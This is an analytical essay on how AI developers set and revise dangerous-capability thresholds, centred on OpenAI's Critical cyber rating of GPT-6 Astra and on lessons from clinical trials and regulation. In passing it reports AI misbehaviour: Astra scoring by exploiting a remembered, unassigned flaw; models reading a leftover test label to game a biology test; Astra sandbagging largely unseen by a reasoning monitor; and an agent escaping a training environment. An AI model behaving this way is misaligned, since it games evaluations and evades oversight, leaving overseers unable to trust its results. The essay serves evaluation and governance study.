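ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns credit for 16 steps, the last of which is running its own code. Reaching the last step in any attempt earns full credit for that flaw. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

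OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had learned about some of the flaws it was tested on during training. In one task described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then ran its code by exploiting a different one it remembered, and still received full credit.

The company then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still ran its own code far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

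OpenAI changed the test after seeing the result, but the change is easy to defend. The old score was alarming, so a new test could only confirm the concern or weaken it, and OpenAI reported both scores. A developer looking for an excuse could have cited the contamination and discarded the old score without running a new test. The new test also selects flaws by when they became public, a clear rule that would make it hard to pick only easy or difficult ones.

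Neither version had a published pass criterion. The system card lists indicative thresholds for its biology tests but gives no ExploitBench score that would have counted as Critical.

#### Evidence on both sides

The verdict relied heavily on attacks that OpenAI's experts supervised without giving Astra any ideas. Astra first broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the core of an operating system within 12 hours.

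Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the threshold refers to "hardened" systems, OpenAI could have used Irregular's findings to argue that Astra was only High. Instead, it gave more weight to its own experts' results, which supported the more burdensome classification.

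### New biology thresholds in the same system card

The same tests also covered a second Critical threshold, for biology. If Astra had reached it, OpenAI would also have had to halt development. OpenAI had used three tests for this threshold. It retired two, added three, and found Astra below the threshold on all four.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
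| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animals' cells certain coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI had good reasons to retire the old tests. One scored DNA designs against another computer model's predictions, so the model being tested could have gained points by copying the other model's mistakes. In the other test, some versions of the model being tested used a label left in the test's software to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI also reported Astra's scores on both retired tests. The scores were far below the old limits, so the switch did not change the conclusion.

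The new limits are less firmly established. OpenAI called them preliminary and based those for the three new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It had begun work on the replacements before testing Astra, but it did not date the limits or say whether it had set them before seeing Astra's scores.

For the lower biology threshold, High, one result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the limit of 80. It had refused many of them, and its score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. This rule is cautious, and OpenAI had used it in earlier system cards, so it did not choose the rule to suit Astra.

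These rule-outs also assume that Astra didn't deliberately underperform. When OpenAI told the model to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately poor answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed without being told to, though Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. In its 2025 framework, the company had suggested using a conservative upper bound on the score when a model might be underperforming, but it reported the four Critical biology scores without one.

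### Astra's release

OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards on the same day. It had trained Astra to refuse more requests, and the model resisted 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards check conversations for misuse and can stop the model if it seems to be acting without authorisation. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

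These look like substantial improvements, but outsiders can't tell whether they were enough. Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level the safeguard had to reach. The public summary gives many measurements, such as the 91.5 percent, but not the required levels. OpenAI kept a fuller report private because it included information attackers could use. That is a good reason to withhold details of how the safeguards work, but a less convincing reason to withhold all the required levels.

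As of early December 2026, OpenAI has apparently not published its revised framework. It said in August that it would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards at both stages but is a separate safety statement. The April 2025 framework therefore seems to be the latest version, and under it the next Critical cyber model would be subject to the same instruction to halt until OpenAI had specified a standard.

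### Did the threshold work?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported her view that giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards matters more than waiting for a fixed period. The Astra case partly supports her. OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous result cautiously, announced it the next day, and accepted delays to a major product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also voluntarily told the US government about the delay.

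This is also evidence against Karnofsky's worry that staff will avoid concluding that a threshold has been crossed if that would stop their work. OpenAI's framework set about as drastic a consequence as a company could write, and the company still reported that Astra might have crossed the threshold. In practice, though, OpenAI could decide which work to stop, what would allow it to restart and when Astra was ready, and it released the model 27 days after the first announcement. Staff may find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous when they expect to control what happens next.

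The threshold can be criticized because OpenAI wrote most of the response after it had the result. It had known since 2023 that it might build a Critical model, and it had been planning for High cyber models since December 2025. If it had written the Critical safeguards then, people could have compared what it did in August with what it had promised. The only instruction set in advance was to halt, which OpenAI partly followed.

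It was also less clear who at OpenAI would enforce the policy. Under the 2023 framework, a dedicated Preparedness team ran the evaluations and proposed changes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July, just before the Astra finding (covered in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

The threshold, which OpenAI had published more than a year earlier, gave the company a reason to slow down and probably made it harder to say nothing. It did much less to determine how safe Astra had to be before work resumed. OpenAI has a chance to do better in biology, where it has not yet reported a Critical model. It has held a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts and is listing possible safeguards. If it publishes those safeguards, and the results they must achieve, before a model reaches the Critical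 threshold, outsiders will be able to check its response.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind faced an easier decision in 2025, because its framework has an alert threshold below each critical level. It concluded in its Gemini 2.5 technical report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1 but not the critical level. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model on the market.

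An early warning is meant to prompt this kind of response, which was a small step compared with withdrawing a model, so Google had little reason to dispute the result. OpenAI had no published early warning between High and Critical, and went from treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High to suspecting that Astra was Critical.

In September 2025 Google changed its definition of the critical level that the alert was meant to warn of. At the time of the Gemini 2.5 report, a model reached that level if it helped enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. The current definition instead refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google described the revision as a way to focus its definitions on the most serious threats.

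It is unclear whether that change made the threshold stricter or looser. A model that made attacks ten times cheaper might no longer meet it if Google expected defenders to stop most of them, while a model that made attacks only three times cheaper might meet it if that led to many more attacks. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but testers can at least try to measure a tenfold saving. Google also tightened the framework by adding tracked levels in April 2026.

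| Episode | Rule beforehand | What changed | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025; no model rated High | Four levels and four categories, including persuasion | Two levels and three categories; new wording for Critical | Mixed; looser on persuasion, stricter on cyber | Lower levels had no practical role; persuasion did not fit the new criteria |
| OpenAI, February 2026; GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | OpenAI's stated reading of the rule, not its text | Looser | It meant the rule only for models with long-range autonomy |
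| OpenAI, August to September 2026; Astra rated Critical | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified | Partial pause, new safeguards, then release | Cautious verdict; response written largely afterwards | Security had to keep up with the model's abilities |
| Google DeepMind, 2025; Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert | Critical level set at a tenfold saving for attackers | Critical level now based on expected severe harm | Unclear | Focus on the most serious threats |

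## How to revise a criterion without fitting it to the result

When OpenAI replaced a contaminated cyber benchmark, it already knew Astra's score on the old one. The change was reasonable, but OpenAI had published no rule for making such changes, so outsiders could judge it only by guessing at the company's motives. Medical researchers and physicists also find good reasons to change a study midway through, when they may already know which change would suit them. They have developed several ways to handle this, all with drawbacks.

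### Planned looks in clinical trials

Doctors check a trial's results along the way so they don't have to wait for the last patient if a treatment is plainly saving lives. But each check is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the risk of a false positive grows with repeated checks when two treatments are equally good.

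| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false positive if each look uses the 5% level | Level each look must use to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Pocock's remedy is to use the stricter levels in the last column, which work only if researchers decide in advance how many times they will look at the data. Pocock gave the example of a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. That difference would have been significant at the 5 percent level in a single test. But this was the last of five looks, and the difference was not significant at the stricter 1.58 percent level, so Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive".

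Pocock's scheme is equally strict at every look, so a trial that runs to the end must meet a much stricter standard than 5 percent. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, a common alternative, are very strict early on, when there are few data, and relax later. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, set looks after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, with significance levels of 0.15, 1.81 and 4.37 percent. The two extra looks, which gave the trial a chance to stop early, raised the planned number of patients only slightly, from 546 to 560.

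The chance to stop a trial early can be valuable. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that stopped after 174 of a planned 690 patients had completed follow-up. Its p-value was 0.004, well below the 0.0125 threshold for stopping at that interim analysis. But trials that stop early tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, because they stop when the data happen to be extreme. They also collect less evidence on side effects.

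### What regulators want settled first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies change a trial while it is running if they planned the change. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) counts a change as planned if the company specified its details before anyone compared the treatment groups, and in nearly all cases before the trial began. The company should state how many times it will analyze the data during the trial and when, what it might change, which statistical methods it will use, and the exact rule for deciding whether to make a change.

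FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US publication of an international draft, makes much the same recommendations and adds that companies should justify adapting the trial at all. It leaves some room for judgement. For example, a company might plan to continue with whichever of two doses works better, then find that they work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The draft recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the company departs from its rule in such a case.

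Both documents cover who may see the results as well as what the plan contains. The FDA strongly recommends that only people independent of the trial's management see comparisons between the groups while the trial is under way. It will often accept a change based only on outside information, such as a safety finding from another study. But even when the outside reason is excellent, it is very hard to show that the company relied on nothing else unless it was blind to its own results.

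The FDA is also stricter about changes that could help a company than about changes that could not. A company may stop a trial early and declare success only if the results cross the boundary it set. It can treat its rule for stopping the trial of a failing drug as a guideline, because stopping for that reason can't produce a false claim that the drug works. Some companies make this second rule binding in return for an easier test of success. If such a company ignores the rule and continues the trial, the FDA will probably treat the trial as failed, whatever the final result.

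The FDA acknowledges that adaptive trials need longer preparation and may need more patients in the worst case. Drug companies have complained that an adaptive design seems to take more effort to justify than a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

### Blind analysis

Physicists often hide the result from themselves while they analyze the data. Someone adds a secret number to the measurements, or masks the part of the data where a new particle would show up. The team then does everything else, including deciding which data to discard and checking the equipment for faults, and reveals the result only after everyone agrees that the analysis is finished. In the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a short-lived particle, people outside the team changed the frequency of the experiment's clock and kept the true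 value secret until the end.

Blinding deals with the problem of the stray passwords in the log files, because a team that can't see its result has no reason to search harder for errors when the result is unwelcome. But some mistakes are visible only in the result, and a team that finds one after unblinding has to correct it knowing how the correction will change the result.

AI developers can apply this directly in uplift trials, as Hong and colleagues did when they amended their criteria without knowing which participants had used AI. It is harder when the test has only one group. The FDA treats any look at the data from a single-group trial as comparative, because everyone knows which treatment the patients received. Most capability tests have the same problem, since they test only the model, with no comparison group.

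A developer can still hide the scores from the person who decides whether a simulated network is faulty. It can give that person the network's configuration and crash logs without revealing whether the model captured the network. It can also mix in transcripts from older models with the names removed. Neither method is perfect, because someone who works with the models every day may recognise one from its style.

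### When to depart from a plan

Some problems will escape any plan. The psychologist Daniel Lakens gives guidance on these in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), which lists five situations that can justify a departure. All five could easily arise in an AI evaluation:

- **An unforeseen event:** a server failure cuts off a third of the attempts.
- **An error in the plan:** the limit is one that no score could reach, like Anthropic's fivefold uplift threshold.
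- **Missing information:** the plan doesn't say how to count refusals.
- **A false assumption that nobody tested:** the plan treats repeated attempts as independent, but the model fails for the same reason every time.
- **A false background hypothesis:** the test makes sense only if the model has never seen the tasks, and it has.

Lakens argues that departing from a preregistered plan can make a test more or less severe, and can make the conclusion more valid. *Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations* (2024) objects that once researchers are allowed to deviate, preregistration no longer helps readers judge how severe a test was. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, sides with Lakens.

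The objection is strong when the result itself prompts the change. We don't know what else the researchers would have changed if the data had been different, so we can't calculate how often such a test would go wrong. The objection is much weaker when the reason for the change has nothing to do with the score. One way to check is to ask whether the same discovery would have led to the same change if the score had gone the other way. A developer can't be trusted to answer that about itself after the fact, so it should write down its answers for the foreseeable cases beforehand.

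It can at least record the rest. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) proposes a standard template for reporting deviations. Such a template is needed because more than half of 459 preregistered studies had added or dropped hypotheses, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*.

### Six tools for AI evaluations

AI developers could adapt these methods without waiting for better risk science, and some have already used parts of them.

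| Tool | Main cost | Closest existing use |
|---|---|---|
| A dated protocol, lodged with someone outside the company | Preparation time before each test | Hong and colleagues' registered trial; Anthropic's expert uplift trials, which had a preregistered limit |
| A log of every departure, with its date, its reason and who had seen the scores | Embarrassment, and material for critics | Hong and colleagues disclosed their changes; Anthropic keeps a public change log for its policy |
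| Results under both the old and new criteria | A less tidy report | OpenAI, for Astra's cyber and biology tests; METR, for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Test tasks held back in reserve | Building more tasks, which lose their value once used | OpenAI's replacement cyber benchmark for Astra |
| A default verdict when the evidence is unclear | Safeguards on some harmless models | Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it applied to Claude Opus 4 |
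| Tightening takes effect at once; loosening needs a delay and outside approval | Mistakes on the strict side last longer | Apparently none |

OpenAI's replacement benchmark only partly counts as a reserve, because the company built it after becoming suspicious. A true reserve exists before the first run, so the developer can't design it with the first score in mind.

Default verdicts for unclear results vary in how much they demand. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework under which a developer that can't rule out a hazardous capability in preliminary tests must run more detailed ones. This is a sensible first step, but it leaves open what the developer should do if the detailed tests are also unclear. Outside review of test protocols is also weak. The same assessment gave one developer 25 percent on this point because the developer sought outside input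 only "as deemed appropriate".

The last tool follows the FDA's logic of being strictest about the changes a company has a motive to make. A drug company wants to find a benefit, so the FDA restricts early claims of success. An AI developer wants to find no danger, so it should be free to lower a risk limit overnight but have to wait before raising one. As with an escape clause, the wait would also make raising a limit less useful for a launch only days away.

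### A contaminated cyber test

The ransomware case, with its 20 simulated networks and limit of fewer than four captures, shows how these tools can work together. Before the test, the developer files a protocol with an outside reviewer. It also has a contractor build 20 more networks to the same specification and lock them away.

The model takes over six of the 20 networks, which crosses the threshold. Two days later, an engineer reading the transcripts sees the model type a password it had never looked for. Five of the networks closely resemble exercises from an online course, and the solutions were on the web before the model finished training. The model took over four of those five, but only two of the other 15.

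This is strong evidence that memory inflated the score. It is also what the launch team hoped to find. The protocol forbids the quickest fix, which would be to drop the five networks and report two out of 15 (13 percent), below the original limit of four out of 20 (20 percent). Nobody set a limit for 15 networks, and nobody would have read the transcripts so closely if the model had captured only two. The protocol also forbids raising the limit to seven, choosing the easiest or hardest reserve networks, and releasing the model with ordinary safeguards while the question is open. The model counts as having reached the threshold until a retest shows that it has not.

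The protocol permits one retest on all 20 reserve networks, after someone who has not seen the scores has checked them against the same course. But a second run gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck, so the retest has a stricter limit, as in Pocock's scheme. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of taking over each network, independently of the others. It would pass the first run about 11 percent of the time. If every failure led to a retest with the same limit, its overall chance of passing would rise to 20 percent. If it instead had to take over fewer than three networks to pass the retest, its overall chance would be 14 percent.

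The stricter limit would sometimes hold back a safe model. A model with a 5 percent chance of capturing each network would fail the retest about 8 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent under the original limit.

In the retest, the model captures three networks. The developer's published report could then read:

> On 4 May the model took over six of 20 networks. To pass a first run, it had to take over fewer than four. On 6 May we found that solutions to five of the networks had been online before we finished training. The model had taken over four of those five and two of the other 15. On 11 May we ran it once on 20 reserve networks, and it took over three. That would have passed as a first run, but our protocol required fewer than three in a retest. We are therefore treating the model as having reached the threshold and will give access only to vetted security firms.

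Some readers will think the developer is being too careful, and they can use the figures in the report to argue that. The developer may agree, but it can't apply a new limit to the current model. It can propose a better test for its next model, get the reviewer's approval and wait out the delay.

### Mistakes on the strict side

One objection to asymmetric rules, which make thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen, is that they lock in errors. Developers will set some thresholds too low, and each revision will tend to leave the rules stricter than the evidence supports. Over several years, a developer could end up guarding against trivial risks. Its staff would stop taking the thresholds seriously, and security teams might lose access to models that could help them defend their networks.

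That would be a serious problem if loosening were forbidden or took as long as the NRC's revision of its cladding limits, but a 60-day delay is much less harmful. The developer can also make its criteria expire, as an application for an aircraft type certificate does, so that each new generation of models gets a new set. The outside reviewer would still have to approve any new criterion looser than the old one, but nobody would have to defend an old limit just because it already existed. Where a criterion requires a drastic response, such as halting development, the reviewer should also be able to correct an obvious error within days.

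It is harder to tell whether a change loosens or tightens a threshold, as with Google's revised cyber threshold and Anthropic's revised one for novel weapons. A developer could apply both the old and new wordings to its last few models. If any model that reached the old threshold would not reach the new one, the change counts as loosening. Not every difference will show up in past models, so the developer should also treat a change as loosening if the reviewer can't tell.

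### Tests that can't wait

The other objection is that protocols slow down urgent work, because the people who would write them are usually the ones who run the tests. If an incident suggests that a released model is more dangerous than anyone thought, the investigation shouldn't wait a week for paperwork.

Developers can avoid most of this delay by requiring a protocol only for clearing a model. Anyone should be free to use any test at any time to look for danger, and the developer can act on what they find. This rule would not have delayed OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, but it would have applied if OpenAI had wanted to use a new test to show that Astra was safe after all.

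Clearing a model would still take longer. A developer can reuse most of a protocol from one model to the next, but it has to keep building reserve tasks, and realistic networks are expensive. A small developer might need to share a reserve with others or rely on a public institute to maintain one. In a close race, a company may lose customers over even a week's delay, and it will be tempted to call the release urgent. But the protocol is meant to guard against that commercial pressure, and the developer can avoid much of the delay by writing the protocol while the model is still training.

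## Who can hold a developer to its criteria

A developer that writes a protocol can also abandon it. A required 60-day wait before loosening a limit offers no protection if the company can repeal that requirement immediately. Nuclear and aviation regulators prevent this by controlling the licence. Frontier AI has weaker outside constraints: laws that mostly hold a developer to its own framework, reviewers who need the developer's permission to see anything, and a proposed agreement between companies.

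### Three laws and their penalties

Three sets of legal rules now cover safety frameworks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2026 |
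| What the developer must fix | Its own thresholds, in a framework it publishes and follows | Much the same | Measurable risk tiers, safety margins and a rule for deciding whether to go ahead |
| Who can check | The public, apart from redactions | The public and a new state office | The EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

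SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the law sets no capability thresholds itself. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a limit the day after a test, release the model that week and explain the change three weeks later. This would probably comply with the law as long as the developer's framework allowed such changes. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

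The California fine is also small. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would risk $1 million per violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU. Publicity would probably hurt a company more than the California fine, but that depends on someone establishing that there was a violation. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's framework, so the state would have had to settle that meaning before it could seek any penalty.

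The EU code comes closest to requiring criteria in advance. A developer that signs it must state what would make a risk acceptable, allow a margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and hold back any model whose risk is not acceptable. But the developer still chooses the risk tiers and the margin.

### Which thresholds the compliance frameworks bind

Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish a second framework to satisfy these laws, alongside the policies described in earlier sections. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document California's law requires and as the public summary of the one the EU code requires. When the new framework came out in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

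The split between OpenAI's two frameworks matters most for the promise to stop work. The highest cyber tier in the compliance framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, including "many hardened real-world critical systems", but omits the instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Instead, OpenAI says that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and that it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. If OpenAI ignored the instruction to halt for its next Critical model, it would break the Preparedness Framework, but a Californian prosecutor would struggle to find the broken promise in the compliance framework. The compliance framework also lists no specific misalignment safeguards for any cyber tier, and those are the safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

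The laws have had some effect on which risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but "harmful manipulation" is one of the four risks in the compliance framework. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

For testing, OpenAI similarly says it decides in advance which levels of performance suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but the final decision "reflects a holistic judgment". It does promise to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would fail. If something materially undermines that case for a model covered by the EU rules, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update its report. This duty resembles Southern Nuclear's duty to reopen closed items at Vogtle but, unlike that duty, continues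 after release.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has made a similar complaint about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin called the company's compliance framework weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and said the framework had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. That is a reasonable defence of having a modest legal document and a more ambitious voluntary one, but it implies that Anthropic can change the more ambitious one without legal risk.

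State law may not last in its current form either. Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of it.

### What METR could see, and what it judged against

Outside reviewers can find problems that no law prohibits. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best examples, and what METR could see varied greatly between them.

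In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A rule for missing answers, written before the survey, would have prevented the counting error.

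The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misaligned models and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great harm rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything.

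This was a judgement of Anthropic's argument rather than a test against a fixed criterion. "Low" has no agreed boundary, so two careful reviewers could accept the same evidence and disagree about whether "low" is the right description.

In November, METR applied Anthropic's written threshold for automated AI research and found that the models might already have crossed it. The review came out five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and may have contributed to that decision. But Anthropic had written the definition METR used and could change it.

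METR had much more access by then, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published the same day, with most of the evidence METR had found most informative redacted by Anthropic, which said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

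Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer who is too friendly to Anthropic, but Anthropic still makes the selection. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic pledged to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it did so in October. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

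OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements, using EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

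| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and staff | A few models and selected alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but decides what falls within agreed redaction categories | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

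Critics of the OpenAI programme say it is not what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the terms fell short of the pledge.

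The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious one for a threshold. Astra was an internal model when OpenAI had to decide whether it was Critical, and under Transluce's terms an assessor who disagreed could not have told the public until after the release. Transluce can at least say which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's unredacted findings.

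Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But in its reviews it publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in three weeks, which is fairly good evidence that these ties haven't made it timid. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave, while a bank can't do that to its examiners, to whom Anthropic compares them. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

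Even an evaluator with full authority needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around such claims. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is built around four claims that OpenAI stated at the outset. One is that strong evaluations do not elicit "subversion", meaning covert attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control. A single clear example would refute that claim, but people could argue afterwards about whether an example was clear. An evaluator could prevent much of this argument by agreeing with the developer beforehand on a few sample transcripts that would count and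 a few that would not.

The OpenAI assessments mainly cover alignment, monitoring and safeguards. None is primarily about whether a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

One company's criteria also come under pressure from rivals with looser ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that all the leading developers share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each successive threshold.

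OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word fragments that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 50 percent lowers the perplexity to 2, so a lower perplexity is better.

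Perplexity has advantages as a criterion set in advance, because a developer can calculate it with little computation throughout training and testers have few choices to make once everyone agrees on the text. But companies would need a text that none of their models had been trained on, and a way to compare models that divide words differently. Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous, such as its tools and the computing power it can use to attack a network. Like training compute, it may be better for deciding which models need closer scrutiny than which are safe.

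Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal also doesn't say whether companies have to agree before a limit loosens. If they do, Downes's criticism is too harsh, but it is about right if each company can decide for itself that its safety methods have improved enough.

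OpenAI's case for acting together is stronger. The company suspended work on its strongest models in September, when an agent escaped from a training environment, and it says it lost ground to competitors by doing so. A shared rule would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but only if companies could verify that their rivals were following it.

### Sealed protocols

Some criteria are too dangerous to publish, and developers will say that publishing others would help competitors. Before testing, a developer can address both concerns by giving a sealed protocol to a regulator or evaluator and publishing only its date and cryptographic hash. The protocol would include the test plan, the pass criterion and the required response. After the test, the regulator or evaluator would publish a short statement on whether the model passed and whether the developer departed from the plan.

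The details determine whether this works:

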